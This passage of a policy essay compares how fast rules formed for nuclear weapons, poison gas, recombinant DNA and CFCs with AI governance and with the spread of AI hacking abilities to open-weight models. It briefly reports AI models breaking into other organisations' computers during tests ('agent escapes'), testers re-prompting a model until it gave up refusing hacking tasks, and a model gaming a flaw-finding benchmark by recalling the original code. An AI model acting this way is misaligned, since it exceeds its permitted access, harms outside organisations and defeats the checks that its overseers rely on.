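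SALT I limited the number of missile launchers, and the ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. The two sides limited defences because a country with a good missile shield might think it could strike first and then stop whatever the enemy had left to fire back. The enemy, fearing this, would have a reason to strike even earlier. By 1972 each side had enough weapons to destroy the other after absorbing an attack, and neither expected this to change.

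The United States and the Soviet Union could also check on each other in a way that had not been possible in 1946. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, notes that both countries relied on their own intelligence to verify SALT I and the ABM Treaty. Satellites could photograph missile silos, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit the inspectors whom Stalin had refused. Technological progress made an agreement possible in this case, and a treaty might have come sooner if satellites had been available earlier.

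Several of these measures followed a scare, but not all did. Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the Cuban crisis. The crisis made governments more willing to agree, and they then moved fast, agreeing on the hotline in eight months and the test ban in ten. For most of the 18 years before 1963, neither superpower wanted an agreement that the other could accept.

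### Good use of time, or luck?

People used some of the years after 1945 to build satellites and weapon locks, and they came to see nuclear attacks as unthinkable. But in October 1962, the world got through its most dangerous nuclear crisis without most of the safeguards that now seem basic, including the hotline, the test ban treaty and the NPT.

American ignorance of Soviet progress may also have helped prevent an earlier war. Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no attack happened, including a war-weary public and the likelihood that the Soviet Union would have invaded western Europe in response. Another was that American officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to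 catch up, so they felt no urgency. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress could have triggered a war.

The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 1% a year during the 18 years from Hiroshima to the test ban. The probability of getting through all 18 years would be

0.99^18 ≈ 83%

If the chance was 5% a year, it would be

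0.95^18 ≈ 40%

The peaceful outcome is only about twice as likely if the risk was the lower figure than if it was the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be about two-thirds confident in the lower one, and one-third confident that the world took a risk that usually ends in war.

Zaidi and Dafoe similarly caution that their study covers a single case, the early nuclear years, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise learning from how people made decisions rather than from how things turned out. Leaders do not seem to have used the time they had carefully. Baruch changed the American plan partly out of vanity, saying he would not be a "messenger boy" for someone else's. American and Soviet leaders agreed to ban tests only after they had built thousands of weapons.

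*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) lists several nuclear agreements that had collapsed or weakened. The United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range weapons, and revoked its ratification of a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Measuring only the time until a treaty was signed leaves out the later years when its protections lapsed.

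### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

McNamara says some experts think nuclear history can guide AI policy, while others find it a distraction. Whether the comparison is fair depends largely on which part of that history is used, because AI is harder to control than nuclear technology in some ways and easier in others.

A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants. An AI model is software, which spreads easily through copying, as Trager points out. Training a frontier model does require large numbers of specialised chips, and Lamberth and Scharre include restrictions on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify an AI agreement. Such restrictions could limit who builds the next frontier model, but they would do much less to limit who uses an existing open-weight model, because running a model takes far less computing power than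 training it. Even for nuclear weapons, the need for scarce materials was a weaker barrier than officials believed, as Groves's misplaced confidence about Soviet uranium showed.

Building a first nuclear weapon has also remained expensive. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, even though the Soviets had spies and the Smyth Report. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability, by contrast, has been falling. Many more people may later be able to afford a capability that only a few companies can afford this year, so a safeguard has to keep working against a growing number of attackers.

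Nuclear agreements needed few participants. Lamberth and Scharre explain that Cold War arms control was easier because two superpowers could settle most questions between themselves, and other countries could then follow. Even now, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison argued in 2023 that AI had just two superpowers, the United States and China, so the same approach might work. But private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes. Even if two presidents agreed on a rule, they would still have to impose it on competing companies and on anyone who had already downloaded a model.

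Preventing AI misuse often means deterring people who do not act for a state. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that governments mostly obeyed the laws of war when their enemies did too. A government that breaks such a rule can expect the same treatment in return. A criminal who releases a computer virus anonymously has no cities to threaten, and someone who wants to kill large numbers of people will not care about a taboo. The treaties between nuclear rivals are therefore less relevant to misuse than the guards, locks and controls on material that kept nuclear weapons away from everyone else.

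Nuclear weapons are also easier to monitor than AI. Inspectors can count warheads, analysts can count silos in satellite images, and instruments can detect a test from far away. An outsider may be able to see a large AI data centre but not what its computers are doing. Restricting AI would also have a higher economic cost, since it is already useful across the economy, while nuclear power had no commercial use in the 1940s.

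Hiroshima showed people clearly what they were trying to prevent. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control them. But software attacks vary in severity, and hospitals can improve their defences after a damaging attack like WannaCry, before the next one comes. A nuclear war between superpowers would have left little opportunity to learn from it.

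AI is easier to deal with in other respects. An atomic bomb cannot shield a city from another atomic bomb, but a model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that will fix it. This defense doesn't require a treaty, but defenders must use the model before attackers exploit the flaw.

Developers can also change or withdraw a model after releasing it, as long as they keep it on their own servers. But this control does not guarantee that they will act early. The American government had similar control over its own bombs and still took about 17 years to start fitting them with electronic locks.

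Finally, governments can now draw on past arms control efforts. After the 1972 agreements, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* examined the 1946 plan's failure for lessons for the next round of talks with the Soviet Union. Lamberth and Scharre find that agreements often build on earlier ones, and that militaries may give up a weapon more readily before they rely on it. For example, countries banned nuclear weapons from space and the seabed before anyone relied on them there.

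Experience has not made agreement quick, though. Trager reports that by December 2021, after eight years of discussing weapons that choose their own targets, governments had found almost no common ground and had barely managed to schedule ten more days of talks.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record gives good reason to expect dangerous capabilities to reach a rival before rules are ready. The bomb required rare materials, an enormous budget and a secret programme, yet the Soviet Union had one four years after the United States. All three barriers are weaker for AI, so its dangerous capabilities will probably spread faster, although only measurements of AI itself can show how much faster.

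The two-decade figure applies less well to AI. Kissinger and Allison argue that arms control took decades to develop and that AI is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. But governments spent much of that time building weapons rather than negotiating. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history compressed tenfold. Less than two years would then separate Hiroshima from the test ban, and the ten months between the Cuban crisis and the ban would shrink to one. Negotiators might be unable to finish in a month, but historically the longer delay came before both sides wanted a deal. If the same is true of AI, earlier agreement on the danger and better ways to check compliance could save more time than faster diplomacy.

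Relying on a scare to produce that agreement would be a mistake. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped produce agreement in 1963 because it ended without a war. A serious but limited cyberattack might do the same for AI, since people could recover from it and tighten their defences. But if the first clear warning were an engineered pandemic, the disaster would already be under way before governments could act on it.

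Tannenwald found that the slow spread of nuclear weapons gave the taboo against using them time to form. This is the closest nuclear parallel to Toner's adaptation buffer, and it supports the idea that a delay can be valuable even when it does not stop a capability from spreading. But the taboo worked on governments, which cared about their reputations and feared retaliation. A delay helps against individual attackers mainly if people use it to install patches, improve safeguards on models, and build defences that don't depend on the attacker's beliefs.

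## How quickly have rules formed for other technologies and for AI?

The time it takes for rules to form varies widely and is not always about two decades. American biologists had rules for genetic engineering three years after the first experiments, but a ban on poison gas that inspectors could verify came 82 years after the first large gas attack.

A rule can be signed decades before it works in practice, so the table below separates three steps. A first norm is a public agreement to show restraint. A binding rule has legal or contractual force. Enforcement means someone can check compliance and penalise violations. The figures in brackets are years since the hazard became known.

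| Case | Hazard known | First norm | Binding rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1915, first large attack | 1925, Geneva Protocol signed (10) | 1928, ban on use in force (13) | 1997, inspections begin (82) |
| Biological weapons | 1915, wartime sabotage with animal diseases | 1925, Geneva Protocol signed (10) | 1975, ban on possession in force (60) | None |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, first gene-splicing experiments in bacteria | 1974, scientists call for a pause (1) | 1976, US guidelines (3) | 1976, threat of lost funding (3) |
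| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, first scientific warning | 1985, Vienna Convention signed (11) | 1989, Montreal Protocol in force (15) | 1990, trade bans on outsiders (16) |

### Two slow cases

Countries had a rule about poison gas before anyone used it on a large scale. In 1899, several governments, including Germany's, promised not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from cylinders instead, which let Germany argue that it had kept its promise. Britain used gas five months later.

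The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war, but it did not ban making or storing them. Many governments reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. Italy joined the protocol but still used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The United States, which had proposed the ban, did not ratify it until 1975.

The Chemical Weapons Convention closed most of these gaps. Governments signed it in 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. It created an organisation whose inspectors can visit chemical plants. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023, 30 years after the signing.

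The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took much less time to negotiate, about three years from Britain's first draft. One reason is that it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments chosen to keep the treaty's official texts, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 20 years after the treaty was signed.

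Governments tried from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose companies' secrets. Laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment as laboratories that make weapons, so a visit provides little evidence of which one a laboratory is making.

Both treaties were mainly meant to restrain states, but an attack by a private group is closer to the kind of misuse that worries AI researchers. In March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier, but the convention was not yet in force. About a month after the attack, Japan's parliament made it a crime to make or possess sarin. A single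 legislature can evidently act far faster after an attack than a treaty conference can, but a law passed then is too late to protect the first victims.

### Two quick cases

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973, researchers put such DNA into bacteria that could copy it, and some biologists worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and researchers appear to have complied.

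In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to replace the pause with safety measures that were stricter for riskier experiments. For some experiments, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its research money. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

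The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Their rules were meant to prevent accidents by researchers who wanted to be careful. At the same time, the Soviet programme was starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons, and guidelines backed by American research grants could not stop it.

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued, and manufacturers disputed the science for years. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts.

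Formal talks on cutting CFCs began in December 1986 and ended in Montreal nine months later, in September 1987. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990, agreeing to phase these chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996.

### What made them quick

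Few people had to agree on rules for gene splicing and CFCs. In 1974, only a small number of laboratories could splice genes, and many depended on the same funding agency. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced its support for international limits in 1986.

Restraint also required fairly little sacrifice. Biologists could postpone a few experiments and continue with the rest of their work. Spray-can makers could switch to other propellants. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for the remaining uses, although some were still in development when governments signed the protocol.

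Visible harm only partly explains how quickly rules form. British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which alarmed the public, but researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Biologists paused their work on recombinant DNA although nobody had seen it cause harm. Gas injured and killed soldiers in plain view from 1915, but a ban with inspections took effect only 82 years later.

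Military rivalry separates the quick cases from the slow ones more clearly. Giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to invade if its neighbour cheated, but giving up poison gas might have, which is why so many governments kept the right to retaliate.

Cheating is also easier to notice with CFCs than with biological weapons. CFCs collect in the atmosphere, where other countries can measure them, but biological weapons leave no such trace until someone uses them or has an accident. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

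Rules formed quickly in the two cases that dealt with side effects nobody wanted, and slowly in the two that dealt with weapons governments thought they might need. These four cases were chosen for their fame, so they cannot establish a general law. AI misuse partly resembles both kinds of case. Companies do not want criminals to use their models, so they have reason to cooperate on safeguards, but governments want some of the same capabilities for spying and war.

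### The timetable for AI

AI has no obvious equivalent of the first gas attack. In February 2018, researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and other institutions published a report warning about malicious uses of AI. ChatGPT, which brought capable language models to the general public, appeared in November 2022. Either date could be the starting point for measuring how quickly rules formed, so the table gives the dates themselves.

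| Measure | Agreed or signed | Takes effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from August 2026 | Commission has requested information, no formal case announced |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | As above | December 2027 and August 2028, after postponement | Not yet in effect |
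| EU ban on AI-generated intimate images | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | In effect, guidelines still in draft |
| California frontier AI law | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In effect |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in effect |
| White House accord | September 2026 | First targets on 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | No start date given for the channel | Talks continue |

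Under the AI Act, a regulator gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models eight and a half years after the 2018 report and three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Both intervals are shorter than the 15 years between the ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force. The American spray-can ban, which took four years, is a fairer comparison because the AI Act applies to only one group of countries.

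### The European Union

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do tasks as different as writing essays and searching code for flaws. Legislators added these rules during the negotiations. A faster process might have produced a law without them, which the EU would then have had to amend.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, acted quickly at first, sending its initial formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

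Progress since then has been slower. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had attacked three organisations during tests. These were failures of control rather than misuse, but the response to them gives an early indication of how fast the regulator works. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the AI Office sent both companies specific questions about the incidents in early November. She adds that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, although companies have to report serious incidents.

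Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October. Its unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the sources are right, a case will open about five or six months after the first disclosure, and any fine will come later.

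Some procedures were also unfinished when the powers began. In October the detailed procedure for imposing fines was still a draft, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The forum that advises the Commission on the Act adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By then the Act had been in force for more than two years.

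The duties for "high-risk" systems have slipped further. These are systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or built into regulated products. The first duties were due in August 2026 and the rest a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. This delay matters less for misuse than the rules on general-purpose models do, since these systems would be of little use to someone planning a cyberattack.

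The same amendment quickly added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexualised images of real people without their consent. Users of the chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of these non-consensual images around the start of 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission is still taking comments on its guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

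That is less than a year from a public scandal to a binding rule. The harm was easy to recognise, few people would defend it, and legislators could add a clause to a law they were already amending. A rule against AI-assisted hacking would be harder to write, because defenders need the same models as attackers.

### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect a year after California's.

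These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Disclosure can help officials learn of a danger sooner and respond faster, but disclosure rules don't require a developer to withhold a dangerous model.

Congress has passed no comparable law. A House task force published recommendations on AI in December 2024. Less than two years later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the task force's ideas, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is an example of the pacing problem, although Johnson also blamed the difficulty of reaching a consensus.

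President Trump's administration has relied on voluntary arrangements instead. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Three months later the framework was still secret, and advocacy organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A confidential review might still catch a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

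On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems, accept outside evaluation, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

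The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December, when US officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January as well.

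Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they have no published standard for judging whether the auditor is any good. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine. The biologists' pause of 1974 was also voluntary, but within two years a funding agency had made its money conditional on following the rules that replaced it. No comparable rules have replaced the accord yet.

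### Washington and Beijing

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that talks resumed under Trump shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026.

At that summit, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to establish a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised another exchange by November but gave no date for opening the channel. On 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.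 He also expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the incident channel. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

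Bessent later said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. An unwritten promise is hard to hold anyone to because each side can remember it differently.

Some observers doubt that China wants more than talks. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese analyst Kuo Yu-jen describes Xi's goal as "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was speaking about the whole US-China relationship, including trade, so his remark is only indirect evidence about AI.

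The Cold War hotline shows how quickly such a channel can open. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line was working 71 days later, on 30 August. An AI channel set up equally fast after the September summit would open in early December 2026. It may take longer, because the two sides have to decide what counts as an incident and how much to reveal about their own models, whereas a nuclear hotline could leave the content of each message to the leaders.

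Wider diplomacy is at an earlier stage. UN members agreed in September 2024 to hold a global dialogue on AI, and the first session opened in Geneva nearly two years later, in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026), the session brought together all 193 member states. It was not meant to produce binding rules.

### Can diplomacy keep pace?

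The Montreal talks took nine months. Establishing the science and winning over industry took up most of the 13 years before the signing, much as the nuclear powers spent years without wanting an agreement. Kissinger and Allison's view that AI is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations is therefore too strong if it means that diplomats cannot work quickly.

The Montreal Protocol also lets its members respond to new evidence. They can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority is broad enough, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratifications. The EU AI Act has a weaker version of this. The Commission can change the amount of computing power above which it presumes a model poses systemic risk, without rewriting the Act. A rule that officials can update is less likely to become outdated, as the House task force's report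 did.

But diplomats may have less time to regulate AI than they had for CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer over decades and did not become more destructive while governments negotiated. Suppose a dangerous AI capability is first used in an attack one year after its discovery. Rules that took three years, like the recombinant DNA guidelines, would leave people exposed for two years after that attack, and rules that took 15 years, like the Montreal Protocol, would leave them exposed for 14.

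AI also meets only some of the conditions that let rules form quickly for some other technologies. Few companies build frontier models, so the White House accord covered much of the American industry with only six signatories, though it did not cover the people who run open-weight models. Companies can offer a safer substitute, such as a model that refuses dangerous requests, but it won't satisfy someone who wants the dangerous answer.

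Visible harm has already occurred, at least in software. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), legislators behind three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". The White House accord followed OpenAI's disclosure by about two months, faster than the first norm in any of the older cases in the table. The accord was also the easiest kind of text to produce quickly, because it asked companies for promises that no one can enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention was quick to negotiate for a similar reason, and the Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades before admitting any violation.

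## How quickly do AI capabilities spread?

AI capabilities spread in months, whereas even the rules for gene splicing, which came quickly, took three years. By most measurements in 2026, the best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The lag depends on the skill and the test, and the next one may be shorter.

### Routes out of the laboratory

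AI capabilities spread fastest through paid access. When a company sells a model through a website, anyone with a payment card can use whatever capabilities the safeguards allow on the day of release. The company can still watch for misuse, ban customers, and reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for approved organisations. An attacker then has to bypass the safeguards or get into an approved customer's account.

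Publishing the weights ends that control, and refusals trained into the model are a weak substitute. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, the testers tried again until it agreed.

A rival can also copy some of a model's skills through distillation, which means putting many questions to the model and training its own model on the answers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's model Fable in this way to improve its own Kimi K3. The article suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's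 answers would have contained few examples to copy. The accusation is unproven, but if the explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of the skills they cover.

AI hacking skills can spread because developers can teach them to a model directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese company, trained its GLM-5.3 model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

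Theft would remove the lag, because a thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have its capabilities immediately, without the monitoring on the company's servers. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2023, when Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers and someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later.

### The falling cost of a capability

Finally, another developer can reach the same ability independently, and this gets cheaper every year as chips improve and researchers find more efficient training methods. If a capability first costs C0 to train and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it costs

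C(t) = C0 / r^t

Researchers disagree widely about r. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later estimated r at about 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, has suggested figures of about 16 and 60, depending on the measure of capability.

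The table shows what each rate would do to the price of a capability that costs $100 million today.

| r | Source | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | $33 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI | $17 million | $463,000 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | MIRI, lower figure | $6.3 million | $24,000 | 1.7 years |
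| 60 | MIRI, higher figure | $1.7 million | $463 | 1.1 years |

The highest rate is 20 times the lowest, but because the difference compounds, the costs differ by a factor of 8,000 after three years. Even a single estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% range for the halving time is five to 14 months, which implies a cost after three years of about $680,000 to $17 million.

MIRI's figures are for catching up with a level that someone else has already reached, which may partly explain why they are so high. A follower knows the goal is achievable, can read about the leader's methods, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. If a developer has tuned a small model to do well on tests, that would also make the cost seem to fall faster than it does.

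None of these rates can safely be extended for long. In three years, nobody will train a copy of today's best model for $463, because the engineers' wages alone would cost more. The formula also leaves out the failed experiments before the final training run. However, these estimates measure only computing power, so cheaper chips would lower the price further. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, an r of 3 would become 4.2, and the cost after three years would be about $1.35 million instead of $3.7 million.

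The cost of training affects misuse mainly by limiting how many organisations could build a dangerous model and give it away. Once one organisation has done so, attackers only have to pay to run the model, which costs far less than training it. One attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost AISI about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models. AISI estimates the cost at $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

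In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU (a graphics processor for home computers), costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

The strongest open models do not fit on such a machine. Even the smaller "Flash" version of GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of the gaming GPU. An attacker would have to rent a server, which leaves a payment record but costs little.

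### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI's main estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It counted the time between that date and the day in question as the lag. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

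The words "not significantly better" make this test easier to pass. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up and was at least five months behind.

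AISI separately measured hacking ability, which is more relevant to misuse. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. AISI also ran each model ten times through The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 matched a model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

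AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures a gap in skill rather than in months.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score for progress towards a working exploit | 24% | 32% | 76% |
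| Exploits giving full control (of 41 flaws) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On average, Kimi K3 got about halfway through the simulated attack, but it completed it once in ten attempts. The best closed models finished it six or seven times out of ten. An attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to work. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

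More recent measurements do not show the gap closing steadily. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index for hacking skills and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. The lag also extends beyond hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models trailed by about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture.

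### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open models lag show their largest known difference between public and private benchmarks. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open models about four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the longer lag on secret ones suggests that makers of open models do this more. The private figure may better indicate how far open models lag in real attacks, which are not on any benchmark.

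The lag also depends on when someone measures it. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch averages over every day, including the days between open-model releases. Suppose each new open model arrives four months behind the frontier and remains the best open model for three months. If closed models keep improving steadily, the lag grows from four months to seven before the next open release. Comparing release dates would give a lag of four months, while averaging over every day would give five and a half.

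All of these figures measure past lags, because they give the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. Defenders want to know when open models will match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that yet. If progress at the frontier comes in jumps, the next lag could be quite different from the last. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open models will reproduce the large improvements it saw in closed models in April 2026.

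Several biases make the lag seem shorter than it is. Epoch mentions tuning to benchmarks, and also that leading companies do not always release their best models, so the most capable models may be better than the ones it can test. Models can also succeed by remembering answers instead of working them out. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had partly reconstructed the original code from memory. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it is unclear how much it affects the comparison between open and closed models.

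Other biases make the lag seem longer than it is. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, as a determined attacker might. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the American models had their safeguards switched off. This was the right way to measure ability, but it overstates the gap in what an attacker could actually use, because ordinary customers of the American models would face those safeguards.

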